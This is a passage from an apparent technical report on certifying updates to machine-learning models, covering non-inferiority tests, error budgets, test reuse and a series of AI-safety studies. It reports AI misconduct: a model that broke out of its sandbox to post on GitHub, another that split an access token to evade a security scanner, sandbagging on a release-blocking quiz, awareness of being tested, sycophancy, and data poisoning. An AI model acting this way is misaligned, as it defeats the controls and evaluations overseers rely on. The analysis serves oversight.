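Each certificate covers one training run, so training on next month's data requires a new certificate. Calculating the box typically less than doubles the training time, and the supplier could build this calculation into the learning procedure. The proof also assumes that the corrupt records did not influence the order of the data, the starting weights or the training settings. An engineer who tries several settings and keeps whichever works best on the month's data breaks that assumption, even if nobody intended harm.

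### Narrow data with broad effects

Certified training treats each record as either sound or corrupt. Researchers have found data that pass reasonable checks but still change a language model in ways that few people reading the records would predict.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller data set. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples whose answers contained security holes without mentioning them. When they then asked the model selected questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning hostile or harmful to the people the model is supposed to help. Some argued that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave practically no such answers. Fine-tuning did not have this broad effect in a control experiment where the user in each example asked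 for insecure code for a computer security class.

The harmful data set differs from the harmless one in that its answers deceive the person who asked. Filters that scan for security holes or hostile statements would not detect this difference, since the first would reject both sets and the second would accept both.

Other groups have since produced the effect in different ways. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) did so with a very small, highly structured change to the weights, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a June 2026 OpenAI study by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, describes fine-tuning a model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, fell by 0.35. Its scores also fell by 0.36 on a test of general misalignment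 and by 0.46 on a set of alignment questions, though neither concerned medicine. The study also describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models learned to cheat on programming tasks and, at about the same point in training, began trying to sabotage safety research.

If a hospital retrains a general-purpose chatbot on its own records and those records contain a run of bad advice, the chatbot may also behave badly on subjects well beyond that advice. A sepsis classifier can only flag a patient or not, so it has no unrelated behaviour to corrupt.

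Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested filters more directly in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded every list that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. They repeated the experiment with a model that had become misaligned through fine-tuning on insecure code, and this time the filter also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The copy still gave misaligned answers nearly 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for control models.

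The trait passed on only when the two models had the same or closely matched starting weights. Cloud and colleagues prove a simplified version of the result: if two models start from the same weights, one small training step on the first model's outputs can't move the second model away from the first, whatever the outputs are about. The lists apparently carry traces of the weights that produced them, which only a near-copy picks up. Learning procedures often meet this condition, for example when the current model writes or labels the data for its successor. A source rule for such data therefore has to record which model produced them and whether that model was acceptable, since reading the data won't show this.

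The size limits may not stop deliberate poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, who trained language models from scratch with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They planted documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the planted documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers deliberately chose a harmless behaviour, and the experiments do not show whether the number stays constant for much larger models or more complicated behaviour.

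So a rule that limits untrusted text to 0.1% of the data would have allowed several hundred times as much text as the planted documents contained. In the toy calculation for certified training, using ten times as many clean records made the direct effect of 10 corrupt records ten times smaller. That calculation gives the maximum effect of corruption on a model with a fixed number of weights. It does not predict how much poisoned data an attacker needs as language models grow. Limiting the number of documents from each source is safer than limiting their share of the data, but with public web text it is hard to know how many sources one person controls.

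Small amounts of data can also improve a model. Jagadeesh and colleagues built conversations around 15 desirable traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 fields such as law, medicine and engineering. They used the conversations in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. They trained one model with the conversations replacing 5% of the usual data, and a comparison model for the same amount of training on the usual data alone.

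The model with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 other tests of alignment, safety and health, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. After correction for multiple testing, 30 of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. In another experiment, the 5% consisted entirely of health conversations, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. Its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks, for instance, rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

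Part of the improvement could come from the model being more cautious or recognising that it is being tested. The model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, up from 13.2%, and 2.7% of everyday requests, up from 1.5%. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only the cases in which neither model refused, the model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. It also did better on 14 of the 16 tests drawn from real users' conversations, which a model is less likely to recognise as tests, but the average gain there was only 3.6 points. These results all come from one company's models, and many of the tests are the company's own.

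The added training also seemed to protect the model against later harmful fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice lowered its score by 0.08 on the general misalignment test and by 0.07 on the alignment questions, compared with 0.36 and 0.46 for an earlier version. But the earlier version had received no reinforcement learning, so any long course of reinforcement learning might have given the same protection.

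A supplier could include data of this kind in every update as a separate control. Health conversations changed how the model wrote code, which is a reason not to judge data by topic. When the grader rewarded general helpfulness instead of the chosen traits on the same conversations, the model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests. The benefit depended on what the grader rewarded, so an assessor who read every conversation but never checked the grader would have missed the cause.

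### Evidence that the approved procedure ran

The learning procedure includes the graders, the code and the training settings. A supplier can keep a run log that lists the data files, the code version, the settings, the random numbers and the test results. It can also record a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and digitally sign the whole log. An auditor can then confirm who signed the log and that nothing in it has changed since. But a signature can't show that the log was true when it was signed, because the supplier could list the approved data and train on something else.

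Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed verifying a training run by repeating parts of it. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals, together with the data used in between. The auditor repeats the training for some of the intervals and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones. Different hardware gives slightly different numbers, so the comparison has to allow some error. Zhang and colleagues (2022) used that allowance to construct false records that passed the check and took less computation than honest training. Fang and colleagues (2023) found further weaknesses in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. The auditor also needs the training data and the weights, which a company may refuse to hand over.

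Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, set out to prove something narrower, that a fine-tuned model differs from a trusted original only in a declared way. Their method uses zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The makers of both models first publish a *commitment* to their weights, which works like a sealed envelope: nobody can read the contents, and the maker can't swap them later. The fine-tuner then proves that the change between the two sets of weights belongs to one of three classes:

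- **Norm-bounded:** the total size of the change to a block of weights stays under a limit.
- **Low-rank:** the change to a table of weights is the sum of a few simple row-and-column patterns, which is how a popular fine-tuning method called LoRA works.
- **Sparse:** no more than a stated number of weights changed.

For a low-rank change, the method turns the tables of weights into polynomials and checks the claimed patterns at one random point. For tables of up to 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a false claim has less than a 1 in 2²⁴³ chance of passing. Shang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, using LoRA with eight patterns per table. The proof was 1.7 megabytes, compared with 216 megabytes for the changes. The fine-tuner took about six minutes to produce it, and the checker took about a hundredth of a second to verify it. When they tightened the rule to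 four patterns, the check rejected every table that LoRA had modified. In separate trials, it rejected all 500 changes that were claimed to have eight patterns but had 16. The software is a prototype that simulates some of the cryptography, so its timings are only a rough guide.

The norm-bounded check looks weaker than its reported results. It gives each change in a block a random plus or minus sign, adds them up, does this 40 times, and rejects the update if any total exceeds a threshold. With the 0.5% error rate that Shang and colleagues chose, their formula puts the threshold at about 4.4 times the permitted size of the change. If the real change were 1.5 times the permitted size and spread over many weights, each total would exceed the threshold only about 0.3% of the time, so 40 totals should catch the violation about once in eight attempts. The paper reports 498 rejections out of 500,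 which doesn't fit the formula. Its outline of the proof also treats an upper limit on the chance of a large total as a lower limit. By the published formula, the check becomes reliable only for changes about three times the permitted size. An auditor would want this settled, since the check covered a third of the blocks in the GPT-2 experiment.

Shang and colleagues state that their method limits how the weights change, not how the model behaves. A model that turned hostile after fine-tuning on insecure code could pass, because Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced that effect with a change made of a single pattern. The supplier could tie the proof to behaviour by taking the size limit from a certified box of weights. If the change is smaller than the distance from the current weights to the nearest side of the box, the new weights must be inside the box, so the new model must meet the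 certified requirement. That distance may be tiny, though, because the limits on the early layers are narrow.

Shang and colleagues prove that if a change has no structure to exploit, a one-message proof with this kind of guarantee must grow in proportion to the number of weights. Full retraining would usually fall outside all three classes, because it can alter every weight substantially and without a simple pattern. This hardly matters for the sepsis classifier, since an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement could repeat the whole training run.

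### A breached control at OpenAI

Many recent language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers or other models check it for signs that the model intends to cheat or cause harm. If a grader in reinforcement learning sees the chain of thought, the model may learn to leave out these signs while still behaving badly. OpenAI's stated practice was to hide chains of thought from graders.

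The control failed in part of the training of several released models. OpenAI built a system to detect this kind of grading automatically, ran it over earlier training runs, and found that some graders had seen the chains of thought. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI showed a draft of its account to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which published an assessment titled *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

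Outside observers had not suspected the problem at OpenAI. Redwood Research's earlier post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, had criticised Anthropic for the same mistake and praised OpenAI for seemingly avoiding it. At Anthropic, graders had seen the chains of thought in 8% of the training episodes for three models. The praise for OpenAI rested partly on its models' apparent willingness to describe bad intentions in their reasoning, which is evidence about the models rather than the training run.

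OpenAI offered evidence that the fault did little harm. Graders that saw the chain of thought gave much the same scores as graders that did not. A measure of how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, without the fault and found no difference in that measure, but it did not do the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

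Redwood Research mostly agreed, and judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the breach had caused. It still worried about effects too small or too specific for these measurements to detect. Two graders that never see the chain of thought might disagree 3% of the time merely because their instructions are worded slightly differently, so comparing scores could not detect a 1% effect. A 1% effect could still matter because the training was so large. Redwood guessed that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), of which up to 1.5 billion could have been affected.

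The review gives an example that the published evidence doesn't rule out. Suppose the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the attempts that the faulty grader scored, and the grader marked it down each time. That would be about 15 in every million attempts overall. (The review's own figure is ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) The model might learn to stop mentioning the desire while its reasoning otherwise stayed the same, and the monitoring measure would not change. Redwood Research put the chance that the training had suppressed such signs at roughly 3%. OpenAI staff told the reviewers they thought the example unlikely but could not share their reasons.

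The strength of the evidence depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. Redwood Research found the account very reasonable if every missing detail favoured the company, and not at all convincing if the company had reported selectively. OpenAI added the most important missing facts after the reviewers asked for them, but it kept the total amount of training secret for commercial reasons. An outsider would need that figure to work out how strongly a small fault could have affected the model. An assessor could require access to such figures before certifying a learning procedure.

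A breach in one training run can also affect models trained later. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, and Redwood Research warns that a later model might inherit reasoning that is hard to monitor. The later model's own training run could follow every rule, so its log would contain no record of a breach.

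## Acceptance tests for each new model

A supplier can follow every rule on data and training and still produce a bad candidate model. Premise 4 of the argument for inherited assurance relies on the acceptance tests to reject such candidates. Any test occasionally passes a candidate that it should reject, and this error can happen again with every update. Tests also miss faults that nobody thought to measure.

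### Comparing a candidate with a reference model

A month's retraining often changes a classifier only slightly, so a supplier who had to prove an improvement every time would rarely release an update. A *non-inferiority test* sets a lower bar. The supplier has to show that the candidate is not worse than a reference model by more than a stated margin, written ε (epsilon). The supplier runs both models on the same patients, works out the difference in performance, and accepts the candidate if

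lower confidence bound on (new − reference) > −ε.

Suppose the measure is sensitivity, the margin is one percentage point, and the test uses 1,000 sepsis patients. The candidate flags 28 patients that the reference misses, and misses 32 that the reference flags, so its measured sensitivity is 0.4 points lower. With 60 disagreements, the standard error of the difference is about √60 / 1,000, or 0.77 points. The 95% lower bound is then −0.4 − 1.645 × 0.77, or about −1.7 points, which is below the allowed −1, so the candidate fails. It would have passed with a margin of two points.

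This candidate may be as good as the reference, but 1,000 patients are too few to rule out a loss of one percentage point. If the two models disagree on 6% of sepsis patients, the supplier needs about 3,700 of them to give an equally good candidate an 80% chance of passing. A margin of two points cuts the number to about 930, but the hospital has to accept a model that misses up to two more sepsis patients in every 100.

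The result also depends on the reference model, and a poor reference lets poor candidates pass. The hospital would therefore also want to test each candidate against a fixed limit, as a Seldonian algorithm does internally.

### How errors add up over 24 updates

A test at the 95% level has a 5% chance of accepting a candidate that is exactly one point worse than the reference. If all 24 candidates were that bad and the test errors were independent, the chance of accepting at least one would be 1 − 0.95^24, or about 71%. This figure is pessimistic because it assumes that every candidate is unacceptable and that none is more than one point worse than the reference. The test is less likely to accept worse candidates, and with 3,700 patients a candidate two points worse would almost never pass. If 98% of the procedure's candidates are acceptable, the chance of accepting an unacceptable one in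 two years is at most about 2%.

Changing the reference model with each update can do more damage. Suppose the supplier compares each candidate with the model now in use, the first classifier has 92% sensitivity, and each update loses just under one point. Every candidate correctly passes the non-inferiority test because its loss is within the margin, yet after 24 updates sensitivity could have fallen by almost 24 points, to just over 68%.

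A real test would reject many of these candidates by chance, which slows the decline. If every candidate is half a point worse than the model in use, a test with 3,700 patients passes about eight of the 24, and sensitivity falls by about 4 points. With ten times as many patients, nearly all of them pass, and sensitivity falls by about 12 points. Collecting more test data therefore makes this kind of decline faster.

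If the supplier always compares candidates with the first approved model, the total loss stays near one point no matter how many updates there are. However, this does not protect later gains. If the classifier reaches 96% after a year, a candidate with 92% could still replace it.

Splitting the error budget addresses the other problem, errors in the tests themselves. Dividing a total risk of 5% among the 24 tests, as with the high-probability guarantee, allows each test an error rate of about 0.2%. At the one-point margin, each test then needs about 8,200 sepsis patients instead of 3,700. Splitting the budget doesn't solve the problem of a moving reference, because accepting a loss within the margin is not an error.

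### Simulations of gradual decline

Drug statisticians call this decline *bio-creep*. If each new drug has to be non-inferior only to the last one approved, small losses add up over a series of trials. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) investigated whether the same would happen to medical software. The FDA had just proposed that manufacturers write a protocol in advance for changing their algorithms, but it had not specified how to decide which changes to accept.

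They simulated classifiers and graded them on sensitivity and on specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom a classifier leaves unflagged. A candidate was acceptable relative to a reference if it was at most 5 points worse on each measure and better on at least one. They ran each scenario 50 times under six policies. The table gives average sensitivity.

| Policy | Candidates slowly get worse: final model | Candidates alternately improve and decline: final model | Training data accumulate: average over the run |
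|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Compare with the latest approved model | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Compare with the first model | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| Error budget with rewards | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

The error-budget policy counts an approval as bad if the new model is unacceptable relative to any model approved before it. A candidate therefore has to pass a comparison with every earlier approved model. The comparisons run in a fixed order, oldest model first, and stop at the first failure. Statisticians call this *gate-keeping*, and with it, extra comparisons do not use up more of the error budget. To be approved, an unacceptable candidate must pass the first comparison in which it really is unacceptable, and the chance of that is no more than the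 error rate of one test.

The budget works by *alpha-investing*, where alpha is the tolerated chance of a wrong approval. The policy starts with a fixed amount of alpha and uses some of it whenever it begins testing a new candidate. It gets that amount back once those tests are far enough in the past (15 time steps in the simulations). Otherwise the alpha would shrink until hardly any candidate could pass. If the hospital used a 12-month window and a 5% budget, each monthly test could have an error rate of about 0.4%. The 5% limit would apply to any 12-month period, so the risk of a bad approval could reach about 10% over two years.

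In the version with rewards, the policy also earns alpha whenever a new model proves superior to the last one that earned a reward. Feng and colleagues chose not to reward ordinary approvals because a manufacturer could then collect alpha repeatedly by switching back and forth between two near-equivalent models.

In the first scenario, each candidate was 2.5 points worse than the approved model on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measures swapped at each step. One update looks acceptable, but two in a row lower both measures. The policy that compared candidates with the latest approved model accepted about nine updates in 200 time steps and lost about 7 points on each measure. The error-budget policies accepted about one update and lost about one point.

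In the second scenario, candidates improved for 15 steps and then alternately declined and improved, ten steps at a time. Nearly every candidate beat the first model, so the policy that used it as a fixed reference accepted about 42 updates, good and bad, and finished 5 points behind the error-budget policies. Comparing candidates with the latest model worked best in this scenario, though it had done worst of the four testing policies in the first scenario.

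In the third scenario, the developer retrained on a growing data set and most candidates were truly better. Every policy that allowed updates eventually reached about 95% sensitivity, but the error-budget policies took longer, so their average sensitivity over the whole run was about 10 points below that of approving everything. Strict testing leads to more missed patients if the procedure reliably improves the model, but it helps if the procedure does not. A supplier needs evidence about the procedure to know which case applies.

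### When the ranking of models changes

The guarantees assume a constant population and data source. Feng and colleagues also simulated populations that varied over time, with candidates that were always worse than the approved model on average. If the ranking of the models stayed the same while the population varied, the error-budget policy still made almost no bad approvals. But if the ranking kept changing, bad candidates looked better at times and the policy approved some of them. The final model's sensitivity was 63%, compared with 77% for the unchanged original model.

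They advise checking that the ranking is reasonably stable before relying on these policies. They also concede that their error-budget policies cannot control errors indefinitely without a large loss in average performance over time. They suggest that a regulator who wants both lasting error control and fast approval of good updates should perhaps not rely on a fully automated approach. Human experts could, for example, carry out a comprehensive review every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling the updates in between. For the sepsis classifier, the stability check conflicts with the reason for retraining, as premise 5 does.

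Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, tried to relax the assumption. Her policy keeps a range of approval strategies, from cautious to optimistic, and gives more weight to those that would have done best on recent patients. It can also abstain, so that the software makes no prediction and incurs a fixed loss δ. She shows that the average loss over all periods stays below δ plus a margin, provided the population changes by no more than a known amount from one period to the next. If a wrong prediction has a loss of 1, δ is 0.10 and the margin is 0.02, the average loss cannot exceed 0.12.

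A program that always abstained would also meet this guarantee, just as an algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" counts as Seldonian. The guarantee covers an average, so single months can be much worse. The policy also needs correctly labelled records from every period, which the hospital gets only after clinicians confirm the diagnoses.

### Testing on the same patients again

With a split budget and a one-point margin, 24 monthly tests on new patients would need almost 200,000 sepsis patients in total. Few suppliers could find that many, so suppliers are likely to reuse test records. FDA's *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software* describes a project with the University of California, San Francisco, on tests for frequently updated algorithms, which is meant to inform the design of PCCPs. One aim is to find a sound way to approve changes using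 a single central test set, since assembling a new one for every small change may be impractical.

A developer who reuses a test set can gradually fit new models to it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with pure noise in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 test records, each with 10,000 random measurements and a label chosen by coin flip, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They kept only measurements whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was large enough in each. A classifier that combined the strongest 500 scored over 63% on the test set. Although the test records had been used only to check individual measurements, the final score was no longer a valid estimate of accuracy.

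Their remedy is a program called Thresholdout, which controls the developer's access to the test set. The developer submits a model, and the program compares its scores on the training data and the test data. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the developer learns only that the test score is similar. If they differ, it returns the test score with random noise added. After it has done this a fixed number of times, it stops answering. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout gave the developer a valid estimate of the accuracy.

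The proven guarantee requires far more data than the experiment did. Under the published theorem, getting 24 answers accurate to within 5 points with 95% confidence would take about 4.6 million test patients, even with the smallest possible budget. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the theorem's settings for direct use, and chose looser ones that worked in the experiment but carry no guarantee. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes a simpler scheme that releases only yes-or-no answers.

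Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, also release only yes or no, and they designed their methods for the smaller test sets common in medicine. Four of the six authors worked at the FDA. First they showed what happens without protection. A simulated developer started with the best possible model, so every change could only make it worse, and submitted 50 changes for testing on the same 100 records. Whenever a change passed, the developer pushed further in the same direction. If every test had a 10% error rate, the developer got at least one inferior model approved in 75% of runs. By the end, the tests indicated that the AUC had risen by at least 0.02, but it had really fallen by 0.025 on average. (The AUC is the chance that a model gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it.)

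Yes-or-no answers help because they limit what the developer can learn. After one answer, the developer's next candidate can be one of two, depending on the answer. After two answers it can be one of four. Over 24 tests there are 2^24 − 1, or about 16.8 million, candidates that might come up, and a supplier can split the 5% budget among all of them. For the sepsis classifier with a one-point margin, this takes roughly 27,000 sepsis patients, but they can serve for all 24 tests. (The estimate is rough because it depends on very small probabilities.)

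If the supplier fixes all 24 candidates in advance, so that no test result can influence a later one, the budget has to cover only 24 tests, and about 8,200 reused patients are enough. A fixed learning procedure can therefore reduce the number of patients needed for testing, even if the procedure isn't counted as evidence about the model. But an update, as defined here, starts from the current model, which depends on earlier test results. To fix the candidates in advance, the supplier would have to train each month's candidate from scratch on all the records so far, whatever the earlier results were, and compare it with a fixed reference.

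Feng and colleagues found less demanding methods for developers who do respond to results. One is *alpha-recycling*, which passes a test's share of the error budget on to later tests whenever a candidate is approved. If the approved candidate was acceptable, approving it was not an error, so its share went unused. If it was unacceptable, the first error has already happened, and the guarantee concerns only the chance of making at least one. In another method, the developer writes down an exact retraining procedure in advance. The more closely the real candidates resemble the planned ones, the easier it becomes to approve good candidates.

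In a simulation with 800 test records and 15 tests, where retraining usually improved the model, an average of two updates passed under the simple split of the budget, 4.5 under recycling, and 5.5 under the method with a written plan. The final model's AUC was 0.75 with the simple split and 0.80 with the plan. The methods ranked in the same order, with smaller gaps, in a trial that used intensive-care records to predict dangerously low blood pressure. All these methods assume that the test records still represent the patients on whom the hospital uses the classifier, which becomes less likely the longer the supplier reuses the records.

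### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

The statistics above concern chance errors on a chosen measure. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and its tests did not measure the update's faults. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the update, put the number of ChatGPT users at 500 million a week.

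OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested the new model. Staff ran automated evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and separate safety evaluations that dealt mostly with malicious users. They also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing its ratings and usage with the old one's. The evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. But none of the evaluations used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy, although company researchers were already studying related problems.

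The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early view was that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test also counted these ratings, and a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would tend to score well on them, so the test was poorly suited to detecting the sycophancy that the added reward had encouraged.

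Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but managers chose to rely on the good numbers instead. By Sunday 27 April, staff had seen that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed its standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or personality, even based on testers' impressions. These changes are sensible, but they make the acceptance tests harder to certify, because nobody knows how often experienced testers are right when a model makes them uneasy, whereas a non-inferiority test has a stated error rate. A certificate that accurately described the old tests would still have allowed the release that led to these changes.

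### Failures seen only in use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes another gap. The company gave some staff limited, monitored access to a general-purpose model that could work on its own for very long periods. The model then did things that the existing pre-release evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access.

One model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post results only to Slack, the company's internal chat system, but the contest's instructions called for posting them on GitHub, a public code site. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to cut it off from outside systems, and then posted its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they met the same barrier, so an evaluation that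 included it could still have found nothing wrong with them.

In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using an access token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never read the whole token. Many safeguards check one action at a time, and each step here could look harmless by itself.

OpenAI turned these failures into new evaluations and trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. When staff replayed a small set of the problem cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since. OpenAI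 gave no catch rate, and the replay covered only kinds of failure its staff already knew about.

The company concluded that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour. If that is right, a developer of such models will keep adding acceptance tests after certification. These tests are part of the learning procedure, so adding one changes the certified procedure, and a certificate has to state who may add tests and whether earlier models must pass them. If the developer does not change the old tests or their pass marks, a new test can only make release harder, so it is easier to approve in advance than a change to the training data.

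### Models that recognise tests

An acceptance test is evidence of how a model will behave in use only if being tested doesn't change its behavior. A sepsis classifier can't respond differently to test records unless they look different from ordinary ones. A language model may pick up on cues that it is being tested, and it sometimes mentions this in its written reasoning.

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI define *metagaming* as a model's reasoning about how it will be graded or monitored when the task itself does not raise the matter. They examined an early version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, at successive points in the reinforcement learning that improved its general capabilities. In alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although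 this training had included no alignment tests. In capability tests, the share stayed at zero, but broader reasoning about grading and oversight increased there as well. More recent training runs also showed an increase.

Earlier work by Schoen and colleagues had found that this recognition affected how often o3 misbehaved. A good test result may therefore partly reflect the test. Later training to improve alignment did not reliably remove the habit:

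| Test | Reasoning about grading or oversight, before and after | Misbehaviour, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log of measurements | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Deliberately doing badly on a quiz, when a high score would block the model's release | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they cannot yet tell whether the log result is a success. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned to leave its reasoning about the grader unwritten. The quiz result is a more direct problem for acceptance testing. If a learning procedure blocks the release of models with dangerous skills, a model that deliberately does badly on the test of those skills will pass.

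Such reasoning was rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with OpenAI's coding assistant, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. These rates count only reasoning that the model wrote down.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya also warn that a common repair could make the problem worse. Developers turn misbehaviour they catch in use into new tests, then improve the model until it passes, which may favour models that are good at telling when they are being watched. OpenAI relied partly on such tests in its response to its long-running model, though it reported that better test results went along with safer behaviour in use.

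### Replaying real conversations

A test is harder for a model to recognise if it is built from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes replaying recent ChatGPT conversations with a candidate model. Software removes identifying details and deletes the old model's reply, and the candidate writes a new one. Automated graders then count how often the replies show each kind of undesired behaviour. After release, staff can repeat the count on real traffic to see how well the first one predicted the model's behaviour.

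OpenAI tried forecasting model behaviour with about 1.3 million conversations, from August 2025 to March 2026, across several versions of GPT-5. It tracked 20 kinds of behaviour, such as lying about tool use or producing forbidden sexual content. Staff registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 Thinking before its release and made those for the other models afterwards. The registered forecasts are stronger evidence because nobody could adjust the method to fit a known result.

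The median forecast error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The worst forecasts were off by a factor of about ten. For behaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the replay predicted both the direction of the change and the new rate much better than OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did. It also did better than assuming the old rate would continue. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the method predicted 92% of trends correctly.

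These errors limit the method's use as a non-inferiority test. Suppose the current model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 replies and the replay forecasts 13 for the candidate. With a typical error, the candidate's true rate could be about 9 or about 20, so the supplier could not tell whether it was better or twice as bad. The method suits tests with wide margins, which check whether a rate has risen several times over.

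Replayed conversations were much harder to recognise as tests than traditional evaluations were. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations came from a test or from real use, the model labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, 5.1% of replayed ones, and nearly all the items in the traditional evaluations. The replay would also have revealed a new fault before release. GPT-5.1 sometimes used a web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search, and an automated review of the replayed conversations detected this. It was the only new kind of misalignment that OpenAI identified in the ChatGPT traffic it studied.

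The replay would probably have been less useful against the long-running model's failures. In its basic form it regenerates a single reply, so it cannot show what a model does over many hours. OpenAI extended it to coding agents by replaying 120,000 sessions from its own employees, with a second language model simulating the computer systems the agent would use. When this second model had access to the original code and records of earlier tool responses, another program could hardly distinguish simulated sessions from real ones. But a candidate model can't find a security flaw in a sandbox if the simulation doesn't include that flaw.

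OpenAI does not expect replaying past conversations to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of including it, so developers still need people who try to provoke rare and severe failures. The replayed conversations also come from users of the previous model, who may ask for different things from a more capable one. OpenAI found that recent conversations gave better forecasts. It also found that much of the error, including the largest misses, came from imperfect imitation of the live system, which engineers can improve.

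Companies usually cannot share the most informative conversations with outside assessors, because those conversations are private. For a companion post, OpenAI therefore repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent conversations from its own users. Estimates from the public data still identified the better of two models more often than chance would. But the average error was larger than a doubling, so an assessor could not use these estimates to confirm that some harmful behaviour had not doubled since the last version.

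## How much models from one procedure differ

A light acceptance test makes sense only if most of the procedure's candidates are good. The example for premise 4 assumed that 98% of them are. A supplier would have to estimate that figure from the models the procedure has already produced, and the estimate is useful only if the next model resembles them.

### Why one procedure gives different models

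Training a network from scratch starts from random weights, and the algorithm usually processes the data in small batches, in random order. A random-number generator determines both the weights and the order, and its starting value is called the *seed*. To find out how much chance matters, researchers train several models that differ only in the seed.

Fixing the seed doesn't remove all the variation. A graphics chip adds many numbers in parallel and rounds as it goes, so the last digits of a sum can differ depending on the order in which the chip adds the numbers. Each training step starts from the result of the last, so these tiny differences can grow over a long run. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, trained two new language models with the same seed, starting weights and data order as an existing one. The new models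 behaved only slightly more like the original than models trained with other seeds did.

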